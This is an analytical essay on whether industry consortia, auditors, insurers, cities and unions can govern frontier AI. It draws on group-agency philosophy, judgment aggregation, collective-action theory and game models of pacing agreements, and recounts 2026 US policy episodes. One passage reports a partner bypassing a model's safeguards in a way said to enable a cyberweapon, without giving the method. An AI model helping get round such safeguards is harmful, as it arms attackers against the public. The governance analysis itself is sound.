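# Can industry bodies, auditors, cities and other groups below the nation-state govern frontier AI?

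## What would it mean for a body below the state to govern frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do most of this work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known in the United States, and China has its own developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The number is small because of the cost of building the best models, which takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and rare technical talent. Srivastava and Bullock (2024) point out in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* that all three favour large firms. They also liken frontier AI to electricity rather than to a particular tool or weapon. Rules for a general-purpose model are hard to write because it has no single use that a licence could cover.

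A frontier AI model can harm people in a country that has no AI developer and no say over foreign ones, for example by helping somebody attack a hospital's computers. Governments usually handle such problems, but one argument holds that states are too brittle to respond and individuals too scattered to have any effect, so groups between the two must do the governing. These bodies below the state are organised groups without sovereignty, including cities, regional governments and private organisations, even international ones.

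### What there is to govern

A company makes and uses a frontier model in stages, and each stage gives outsiders different things to regulate. The company first needs chips and electricity. Nvidia designs many of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the data centres that house them need land, a grid connection and usually a permit. In training, the company runs thousands of chips for weeks or months to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A rule for this stage might cap the computing power used in a training run or require tests partway through. Once training ends, the company can use the model internally, for instance to write code for the next one. Outsiders see the least of this stage, and rules about products do not cover it. The company can then release the model as an online service, which it can later restrict, or publish the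 weights, which cannot be recalled because anyone can copy them.

Governing any of these stages involves three jobs: setting rules, checking conduct and imposing consequences. For example, a rule might bar companies from releasing a model until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps novices make biological weapons. Someone must decide how much help is too much. Someone must inspect the results and confirm that the company releases the same model that was tested. Someone must also punish breaches, whether through a fine, expulsion from an association, or the loss of insurance or computing power. Different bodies can do different jobs, but if none imposes consequences, compliance is voluntary.

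The consequences a body imposes need not look like punishment. Srivastava and Bullock distinguish three kinds of power: instrumental power, which a lobbyist or regulator exerts directly; structural power, which comes from holding a position that others depend on; and discursive power, which shapes what people want and regard as normal. A private body has no police, so it will mostly need structural power.

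### When a group can act

When people say that "the AI industry" should slow down or that "the international community" should step in, they may not be naming anything that can make a decision. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out three conditions for agency from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent must have representational states (beliefs about how things are), motivational states (desires or preferences), and the capacity to process the two and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions. A group of AI developers could too, if it had a settled way of judging how dangerous a model is, an agreed aim, and staff or members who would carry out the resulting decisions.

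That is the sense of "collective agent" that matters for governing: a group with a procedure for forming decisions as a group and the means to carry them out. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, gives a longer list of conditions for what she calls an institutional moral agent, a group that can bear duties and blame in its own right. In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014) she requires:

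- an identity that is more than the sum of the members' identities;
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a position different from that of some, or even all, of its members;
- mechanisms that turn group decisions into action;
- an identity that lasts over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit, so that outsiders are not alone in treating it as one.

A mere set of people fails these conditions, although it may still get things done. *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (Schwenkenbecher, 2013) describes five strangers who come upon a car crash. Two of them secure the road, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. They act jointly and save a life, yet they have no rules for making decisions and will disperse within the hour. Five AI companies that each halted a project on hearing of the same accident would be in a similar position,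 because nothing would bind them to act the next time.

Philosophers disagree about the cases in the middle. Erskine's hard case is the coalition of the willing, a temporary, self-selected group of states formed to meet one crisis. She thinks such coalitions generally aren't moral agents, because their members only bargain with one another and have no established procedure for turning their separate positions into a common one. Stephanie Collins replies in *Are 'Coalitions of the Willing' Moral Agents?* (2014) that they can be. Her account in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations* is permissive. It requires that members commit to abide by the results of a procedure, that the procedure depend on members' input but remain distinct from any member's private reasoning, and that members' actions in carrying out its decisions count as the group's. Five friends at the beach who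 talk until they agree on lunch would probably meet these conditions, but "the affluent" and "the West" would not. "The AI industry" looks much more like those two than like the friends.

Erskine's stricter standard seems the better guide for governing AI. The friends have little at stake, and any of them can go to a different restaurant. A company that has to shelve a product may lose billions, and the group's decision has to hold even when that company wants to leave. Pettit (2023) counts an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency. Both matter here because an outsider who deals with an association of developers needs to know who speaks for it and that a promise it makes in March will still hold in June.

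Erskine insists that moral agency exists at several levels at once, so a developer that joins an association remains responsible for its own conduct. Collins observes that a committee cannot act on a consideration that its constitution forbids members to raise. If an association's remit covers only the technical quality of safety tests, a member who thinks that nobody should build the model at all cannot bring that objection into the decision.

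### Three labs and one model

Erskine's demand for a procedure that can commit the group sounds like a formality. In fact an ordinary vote can fail to provide one.

Suppose three labs form a consortium, an organisation that competing companies set up and fund for a shared purpose. Its charter says it will block a release if and only if the model is dangerous and the safety test is reliable. Lab A thinks both conditions are met. Lab B thinks the model is dangerous because of its experience with similar systems, but it doesn't trust the test. Lab C trusts the test and takes the result to show that the model is harmless.

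| | Is the model dangerous? | Is the test reliable? | Block the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | yes | yes | yes |
| Lab B | yes | no | no |
| Lab C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each lab reasons correctly, but the consortium ends up holding that the model is dangerous, the test is reliable and the release should go ahead, which contradicts its charter. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, recounts their example of three judges who must decide whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it and therefore whether the defendant is liable. The judges' votes fall exactly as the labs' do. The general problem is called the discursive dilemma.

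A better voting rule will not remove the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) proves this for any agenda that contains at least two independent claims and their conjunction. The proof covers rules that accept every possible combination of rational individual views, give all members equal weight, and treat all propositions alike, so that the group's view on each depends only on the members' views on that one. No such rule can guarantee a collective set of judgments that is complete, consistent and closed under logical implication. The consortium therefore has to relax one of the conditions on the rule or give up part of that guarantee.

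The consortium could vote only on the two reasons and draw the conclusion from its charter. It would then block the release, even though two of the three labs oppose the block. List and Pettit think this approach is workable where members can agree on which questions come first, but often they can't. It also invites tactical voting. Lab B opposes the block and could prevent it by switching its vote on danger to "no", since danger would then be voted down two to one.

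List discusses a looser version, in which members take the questions one at a time and earlier answers constrain later ones. He warns that whoever sets the order can steer the result. If the three labs vote first on blocking and then on the test, they reject blocking and find the test reliable. Those two answers imply that the model is not dangerous, so the consortium must say so, although two of its three members believe the opposite.

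Requiring more than a bare majority also restores consistency. The threshold must be above (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is dropped. Here k is three, so more than two thirds of the members must accept a proposition. If three inconsistent propositions all passed, fewer than a third of the members would have rejected each one, so at least one member would have accepted all three. That can't happen if every member is consistent. The drawback, List notes, is stalemate. With three labs, "more than two thirds" means all of them, and no majority in the table is unanimous. The consortium would have no view on the danger, the test or the block, and the model would be released unless the charter forbids release without approval.

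Members have three other ways around the problem, which rely less on arithmetic. They can talk until their views line up on a single scale from most to least cautious. The middle member's judgments then win every vote, so the group's judgments are consistent if that member's are. Competitors with different products at stake may not reach that alignment in the cases that matter most. Members can also give a person or a small board the authority to settle contradictions, subject to appeal, which List and Pettit compare to the role of company directors. Or they can vote only on whether to block and say nothing about the reasons, but then the consortium can't explain its decisions to a developer it blocks or to the public exposed to a model it allows.

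A consortium of competitors probably needs two of these devices together: a charter that fixes which findings lead to a block before a model is in dispute, and a panel of people who do not work for the labs to vote on those findings. Without the panel, Lab B's temptation remains. Even with both, some of the difficulty would build up over time, because earlier votes limit later choices. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut everything else. Similarly, a consortium that adopts a danger threshold in January and approves a test in June has already settled much of what it must do about a model that crosses the threshold in September. Members who did not foresee this will want to reopen the earlier votes.

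### The candidates and the tests they face

Several kinds of body might take on some or all of the three jobs:

- Industry consortia could write shared safety rules, or agree among their members to slow down.
- Sector standards bodies could turn general aims into technical requirements, and with powers to check members and punish breaches would become self-regulatory organisations.
- Auditors could inspect developers' safety practices; those that specialise in this, usually under a government licence, go by the name of independent verification organisations.
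- Insurers could charge more for risky conduct or refuse to cover it.
- Cities and regional governments could pass laws where national law leaves them room, and use their hold over land, permits and public purchasing.
- Organised employees and scientists could withhold their work or make dangers public.

Some of these labels cover both organizations that can make decisions, such as a single insurer or a trade union, and groups that cannot decide anything collectively, such as "the insurance market" or "the staff".

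Five questions then apply to each candidate. Can it decide as a group? Does it control something developers need? Does it cover enough developers? Can it act fast enough? Does it answer to those affected?

In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), Erskine argued that to be assigned a duty, an institution must be able to decide and act, and must also have the conditions it needs to carry out that duty. She contrasted effective states with those that are sovereign only in name. An association with an excellent voting procedure but no control over chips, capital, insurance, staff or market access is like a state that is sovereign only in name.

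Coverage matters because of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to companies or places outside the restriction. If four developers hold back a dangerous model and a fifth does not, the fifth may release a similar one a little later. But each extra member makes agreement harder. If decisions require more than two thirds of the votes, a consortium of nine needs seven, so any three members can block a decision. How fast a body needs to act depends on how fast the technology changes. Developers release new models every few months, so a standard that takes three years to write will describe systems no longer in use.

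To answer to those affected, a body must be accountable, meaning that it has a duty to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A consortium answers most naturally to the companies that pay for it, an auditor to its clients and a union to its members. Most people whom a frontier model could harm belong to none of these groups.

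## Are states too brittle and individuals too atomistic for the task?

The case for bodies below the state starts from two complaints. States are brittle: they fail abruptly when one government changes course, stalls or cannot get past a rivalry. Individuals are atomistic: each acts singly, has no effect on the outcome and has no way to coordinate with the rest. Written out in steps, the argument is:

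1. Somebody has to restrain the developers of frontier AI.
2. States are too brittle to do it.
3. Individuals are too atomistic to do it.
4. Apart from states and individuals, the only candidates are collective agents between the two.
5. Those collective agents are much less brittle than states and much less atomistic than individuals.
6. So they must do the governing.

Premise 4 is close to true by definition, provided that treaty organisations are grouped with the states whose consent they need. The real disputes are about premises 2, 3 and 5. The conclusion that "they must do the governing" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that these bodies should replace states or work alongside them. Evidence that states are unreliable supports the second reading much more than the first.

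### Washington changes course

The United States is the obvious place to test premise 2 because many of the leading developers are American. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May 2026 that would have asked developers to show the government their advanced models voluntarily before release. One draft set the period at up to 90 days before release, but some companies wanted 14. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that Trump postponed the signing that day because he thought the order could be a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

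A White House team had spent months negotiating the text of the AI order. According to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*, the adviser David Sacks talked Trump out of it in a last-minute call, which surprised both the chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* relays an account in which Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump beforehand. Musk denies this, as does Zuckerberg's company, Meta.

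Trump then signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It kept the review voluntary and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to force two models offline anyway. By July the administration was considering an independent watchdog with industry input (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*). Officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By September the developers, who had first wanted federal oversight, were reportedly planning their own standards body (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier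 AI*).

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on audits and internal controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as going in the opposite direction from June's review scheme. A developer planning around federal policy would have had to start again about once a month.

The November elections may change the direction of policy again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats' new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a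 special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions. The majorities fall short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and of the two thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. More stalling is at least as likely as a sharp turn towards regulation.

Not every swing of this kind is a defect, though. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. When policy changes because voters objected to it, the state is answering to the people it governs. The cancelled signing in May is better evidence of brittleness, because only a small circle had any part in it.

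### Rivalry with China

The United States and China would probably both be safer if both restrained their AI developers. But each has reason to fear that the other would pull ahead, so neither wants to go first. Talks and hotlines can prevent misunderstandings, but they won't make either side more willing to go first unless each can check what the other is doing.

American chip policy shows how hard it is for even one side to keep a consistent position. Lau and colleagues recount that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November the department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas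 data centres, while members of Congress circulated a bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips.

Chinese developers are making some controls impossible by publishing their models' weights. The South African news site TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, believes security comes from broad access and released his latest model openly. Governments cannot recall a model once its weights are public, but neither can a consortium or an insurer, so this limit counts equally against all of them.

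### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The strongest evidence against premise 2 comes from the same government in the same summer. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, built on Mythos 5, a system with stronger cybersecurity abilities. On 12 June, a few days after the launch, the government ordered the company by letter to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

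The order came from the Commerce Department, as a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Neither Congress nor a court had a part in it, and the voluntary review scheme of 2 June did not supply the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the legal basis. The department used an "is informed" letter, a tool in the Export Administration Regulations that lets officials tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Commerce cited two provisions:

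- 15 CFR 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China;
- 50 USC 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The first provision fits badly, because the order covered foreigners from everywhere and the letter did not explain what the military-intelligence use was. A deeper difficulty is that using Fable 5 may not count as an "export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. But somebody who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and officials have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its replies, a practice called distillation.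 Harvard Law Review finds that answer weak, because people can also reverse-engineer a program from the machine-readable form in which companies sell it, yet the regulations exclude that form from the rule on releases to foreigners.

Rozenshtein (2026) was more generous to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written on 15 June, the day before the letter became public. He thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, since some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he thought Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass exposed a few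 minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the models would return the next day. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

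With one letter, the US government had a leading model withdrawn from users everywhere within hours, against the wishes of the company that made it. No body below the state has done anything comparable, so premise 2 is false if "too brittle" means "too weak". The episode supports the premise if the phrase means "too erratic", because the government acted without published standards and reversed itself in under three weeks. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the order also hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. The government plainly has the power to impose consequences, but it lacks a settled way of setting the rules and checking the facts first, and other bodies might do those jobs.

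### What the EU can now do

The European Union is a union of states, and its AI Act is a much steadier instrument. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

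The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

One leader's change of mind cannot undo the EU's AI Act, because the Commission must propose any change and the Parliament and the member governments must agree to it. A provider can also challenge a fine before the EU's courts. But the need for agreement also makes the rules slow to revise when the technology changes.

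These powers also have gaps. They depend on a company wanting to sell in Europe, and they mostly don't cover models that a developer uses only internally. A recall could remove a dangerous service from the European market while it continued elsewhere. Enforcement also takes political will, which American trade pressure could weaken. Still, the EU and the United States need not fail at the same time or for the same reason, so Premise 2 describes single governments better than it describes states taken together.

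### Why millions of people may do less than five companies

A well-known economic argument supports Premise 3. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act to further it. Everyone enjoys a benefit such as clean air or a safety law, whether or not they helped bring it about. Each person therefore bears the full burden of contributing but receives only a small share of the benefit.

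Suppose a safety rule would be worth $50 to each of ten million people, or $500 million in all, and a $1 million campaign would secure it. If every dollar raises the chance of success equally, a $20 donation raises it by 0.002 percentage points. That increase is worth $10,000 to the group but only a tenth of a cent to the donor, so a self-interested person would keep the $20.

In Olson's terms, a member will pay for the whole good alone only if F × V > C, where V is the group's total gain, F is the member's share of it and C is the cost. Here each citizen's share is one in ten million, far below the one in 500 (C/V) that it would have to exceed. Suppose the rule would cost five developers $100 million in total, or $20 million each, and a campaign to defeat it would also cost $1 million. Any one of the developers would then fund the campaign alone. The public may therefore lose even though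 it has five times as much at stake as the developers.

Olson thought that large groups could organise if they offered "selective incentives", which are benefits only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. A union might offer its members insurance or legal help, for example. His theory therefore supports premise 3 for the general public, but it counts against premise 5, because the bodies that form most easily are small groups with a lot of money at stake, which in frontier AI are the developers.

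The premise that individuals are too atomistic also has exceptions. If the reports about Sacks are right, he used his access to the president to affect federal policy more in one morning than most organisations do in a year. Employees with rare skills also have some leverage, through open letters or resignations. The premise is most plausible for people with neither access nor scarce skills, which describes nearly everyone exposed to the risk.

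### Does one person's contribution matter morally?

Olson assumed self-interest, but climate ethics raises a harder problem that applies even to people who care about others. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong imagined driving a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. Global warming will do great harm, but his drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of it, and no flood or heatwave would be milder if he stayed at home. He tested a series of moral principles and found none that clearly showed the drive to be wrong. This argument from causal inefficacy extends easily to someone deciding whether to cancel a chatbot subscription.

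One common reply appeals to expected effects. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. Likewise, if a developer reconsiders a policy after every 100,000 cancellations, a single cancellation has a one-in-100,000 chance of prompting a very large change. Critics such as Mark Budolfson object that real supply chains have slack that absorbs small changes, so the chance that one purchase matters may be far lower than the average suggests. A company with abundant investment and a waiting list for its computing power has plenty of slack.

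The argument also does not go far enough to support premise 3. Sinnott-Armstrong thought that governments had to solve the problem and that individuals should press them to do so. An act that is useless when one person does it alone can be worthwhile as part of an organised effort, which suggests that people have a duty to organise.

### A duty to form the missing group

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Collins argues that individuals can each have a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, which would then acquire the duty to solve the problem. She holds that only agents can have duties to act, so a mere crowd cannot have the duty to solve it. She also holds that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so no single member can have a duty to do what only a group could. For frontier AI, steps towards forming a collective might include founding an association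 of independent testers or joining a union that bargains over safety.

Bill Wringe goes further in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), arguing that humanity as a whole can have an obligation without being an agent. In his view, somebody must be able to receive and act on the obligation, but individuals can do that as members of the whole. Schwenkenbecher disagrees. She accepts that the five strangers in her car crash example can jointly hold a duty, but she thinks it implausible that humanity jointly holds a duty to stop climate change, because all the people on Earth cannot act together as the strangers did.

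Her objection seems right for AI too. "Humanity must control AI" doesn't give anyone in particular a task. Under Collins's version, people at least have a duty to start building a group, and the duty is strongest for those who could do so without undue sacrifice: senior researchers, large investors, insurers and officials. But joining a group can also be ineffective, since one more member may make no difference to a union of 50,000. The duty is easiest to defend for founders and early joiners, because the group may well fail without them.

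Erskine applies a similar thought to organisations. Her 2022 essay on existential threats and Australia's role uses the phrase "coalitions of the obligated", in contrast to the more familiar "coalition of the willing". Members of such a coalition have a duty to contribute, and not just the option of joining, because the danger is grave and no existing institution can deal with it alone. The duties fall on the members, which are already moral agents, according to what each can do alongside the others, so the coalition itself does not need to be one.

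This suits a field in which one organisation has the models, another the testing skills and a third the legal power. It also weakens the case for bodies below the state taking over, because states are often the most capable members and cannot use their own brittleness as an excuse. Enforcement is the main weakness, since a developer that ignores its duty to join deserves blame but can still go on training its model.

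### Many centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, offers the best evidence that groups between the individual and the state can govern. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases of people who shared a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation system and sustained it with their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and the local official who fined offenders had a reason to check it because he kept half of each fine.

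Ostrom found that long-lived arrangements tended to share certain features. They had clear boundaries, and users helped make the rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties rose with repeated offences, and users could settle disputes at low cost. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and larger systems nested small bodies inside bigger ones.

Ostrom later applied this thinking to climate change. *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) argues against waiting for a single global treaty. In polycentric governance, several partly independent centres make decisions at different levels. A city can cut emissions now and get cleaner air immediately, others can copy what works, and if one centre fails, the rest can continue. She acknowledged the drawbacks, including leakage, inconsistent policies, free riding and poor certification.

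Frontier AI resembles her cases only in part. Villagers who overgraze a pasture ruin it for themselves, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. Outsiders also cannot easily see what a developer does inside its data centres, while villagers can count each other's cows. Partial success helps less, too, because a single developer that ignores a restriction could release the model that helps somebody start an epidemic, whereas the atmosphere benefits even if only half the world's cities halve their emissions. Polycentric governance looks more promising for testing methods, incident reports and security practices, where each improvement helps even if others lag behind.

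Another objection is that having many centres of authority may leave nobody responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Suppose a model passes an audit and then helps somebody shut down a hospital. The developer relied on the auditor, the auditor applied the standard, the standards body left enforcement to the government, and the government assumed that the insurer had assessed the risk. Each may have done its job reasonably well. Overlap gives protection only when at least one body has a duty to act if the others don't, and everyone knows which body that is. Ostrom's nested systems can meet this condition, but voluntary schemes that developed separately probably won't.

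### Do bodies in the middle inherit both weaknesses?

Premise 5 now looks doubtful. A consortium can be as brittle as a government, because a large member may leave, a new chief executive may lose interest, or two members may have a commercial dispute. It may even be more brittle, since a government that changes its mind still has courts, officials and laws in force, while a voluntary association may have only its members' goodwill. Bodies below the state can also be atomistic, in which case Olson's problem recurs among organisations. If a single city refuses a data centre, or a single auditor refuses to sign off a model, the developer may simply go to another.

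As his theory predicts, five or ten organisations can watch one another and notice who has stopped contributing, which ten million citizens cannot do. This advantage makes cooperation possible, but the organisations may not cooperate for the public's benefit.

How useful these groups are as a backup to the state depends on whether they fail at different times from it. If government enforcement and a private scheme each break down one year in three, and their failures are independent, both are down together only one year in nine. If the private scheme fails whenever government enforcement does, the public has no protection one year in three, the same as without the scheme.

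Several of the 2026 arrangements look closer to the second case. The September accord is a White House project, and administration officials met its signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an external auditor by the end of the year and says that the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by the end of January. The accord contains no penalty to make the companies continue if the White House loses interest. An insurer that can refuse cover, or a group of engineers whom a developer cannot replace, has leverage over the developer that does not depend on who is president.

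## When can competing developers restrain themselves together?

In a pacing agreement, developers agree to slow the advance of capabilities while safety work catches up. If no government enforces the agreement, each company will keep to it only while it gains more by complying than by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show when that is the case. The payoffs below are illustrative, but they show which changes would make an agreement hold or fail.

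### Two labs and a promise

Two labs release a new generation of models each round, and each chooses to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are fast, each earns 1, because they spend heavily on the race and neither gets ahead. If only one is fast, it earns 5 and its careful rival earns 0.

In a single round, each lab does better by being fast, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other lab holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other lab is also fast. Both labs therefore end up with 1 when they could have had 3, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

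Repetition gives the labs a way out. Each can promise to stay careful until it catches the other cheating, and then to go fast for ever. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in any round, and let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one dollar earned next round. Cheating once gains a lab 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. With probability q the other lab catches it, and it then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. Those losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so cheating does not pay if 2 ≤ q × 2δ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to:

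δ ≥ (5 − 3) / ((5 − 3) + q(3 − 1))

If the labs always catch cheating, they can sustain mutual restraint with a discount factor (the weight they give the next period's payoff relative to this one's) of 0.50. They need 0.80 if they catch cheating a quarter of the time, and 0.91 if they catch it a tenth of the time.

Ordinary impatience would rarely be a problem. A company that discounts future profit at 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.98 per quarter. The bigger threat is that the contest might end, perhaps because one lab gains a lead that nobody can close. If there is a 20% chance each round that it ends for good, a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Cooperation then fails if the labs catch only 25% of cheating per round (q = 0.25), because it needs a discount factor of 0.80. They would have to catch at least 39% to restore it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses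 the same 20% chance in its AI race game, but only from the fifth round onwards, which makes the expected length nine rounds.

An end date that everybody knows would be worse still. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both labs cheat then. They then have no future cooperation to lose by cheating in the round before, so they cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

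### Where real labs differ

The two labs in this game are equal, their payoffs never change, and neither can tell from its own poor results that the other has cheated. Real stakes probably grow as models improve, so the reward for cheating may be far larger in a later round than when the labs made their promise. Real labs also misjudge each other. If a careful lab faces a 5% chance per round of a false accusation that ends cooperation, the discount factor needed at q = 0.25 rises from 0.80 to 0.87. Stricter monitoring can therefore make cooperation harder to sustain if it produces many false alarms.

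Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, raised related doubts about two-choice games in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies can invest in safety to different degrees, and they can cheat unintentionally by failing to foresee the consequences of neglecting it. It may also be unclear whether a company has broken its word. Askell and colleagues stressed that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research.

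This analysis comes partly from their paper, which names five things that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to the payoffs above: a higher reward when both labs are careful (the 3), a smaller loss for a careful lab whose rival cheats (the 0), a smaller gain from cheating (the 5) and a worse result when both race (the 1). The fifth is trust, the probability p that a lab assigns to its rival's cooperation.

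Labs need much less trust in each other when they interact repeatedly. Suppose the rival either keeps its promise or races from the start, and the labs always catch cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, a lab that starts carefully earns a total of 30 against a trustworthy rival and 9 against a racing one. A lab that starts fast earns 14 and 10, respectively. Starting carefully therefore pays more on average if p, the probability that the rival keeps its promise, exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. With a discount factor of 0.72, p must exceed about 24%. In a single round, racing would pay more however much the lab trusted its rival.

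### A third lab outside the agreement

If a third developer refuses to join and always goes fast, it takes customers from careful labs, and each of them loses 1 per round. Fast labs keep up with it and lose nothing. Two careful members now earn 2 each instead of 3. A member that cheats therefore gains 3 instead of 2, and loses only 1 per round if it is caught.

| Chance of catching a cheat each round | Discount factor needed, no outsider | Discount factor needed, fast outsider |
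|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With a discount factor of 0.72, the agreement now fails even if the members catch every cheat. If the outsider reduced each careful lab's payoff by 2 per round, careful labs would earn no more than racing ones, and no degree of patience would sustain the agreement. This leakage among companies is damaging because speed protects a member against the outsider. If the outsider reduced the payoffs of fast and careful labs alike by 1, the thresholds would not change.

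A developer outside the agreement may be harder to ignore if it is abroad, because governments care about relative strength. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents an economy's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If that multiple is one, two equal rivals score zero whether both rush or both hold back, so only lower risk can justify joint restraint.

Leakage may take a while to do its damage, because a follower learns much of what it knows from the leaders and so slows down when they stop. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, but the mechanism could apply to companies too. His calibration assumes that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts, which implies that about 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader. No one has measured that share directly.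 If both countries pause for a year while their computing power keeps growing, a follower that then cheats needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

### Is the most careless lab the only one that counts?

Whether an outsider ruins the agreement also depends on how individual efforts combine to produce safety. Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) describes several kinds of shared problem, including three that his fellow economist Jack Hirshleifer had distinguished in 1983. In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox, for example, could return from a single country that failed to eliminate it. In an aggregate-effort problem, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the result depends on everyone's combined contributions. In a best-shot problem, one good enough effort protects everyone, as when one country deflects an asteroid.

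Frontier AI involves all three. A new defence against cyberattacks is a best shot if its inventor shares it. Preventing accidents is closer to aggregate effort when each lab's experiments carry a separate risk, because one careful lab removes its own share of the danger. Withholding a particular dangerous ability looks more like a weakest link, because a single developer can release what all the others hold back.

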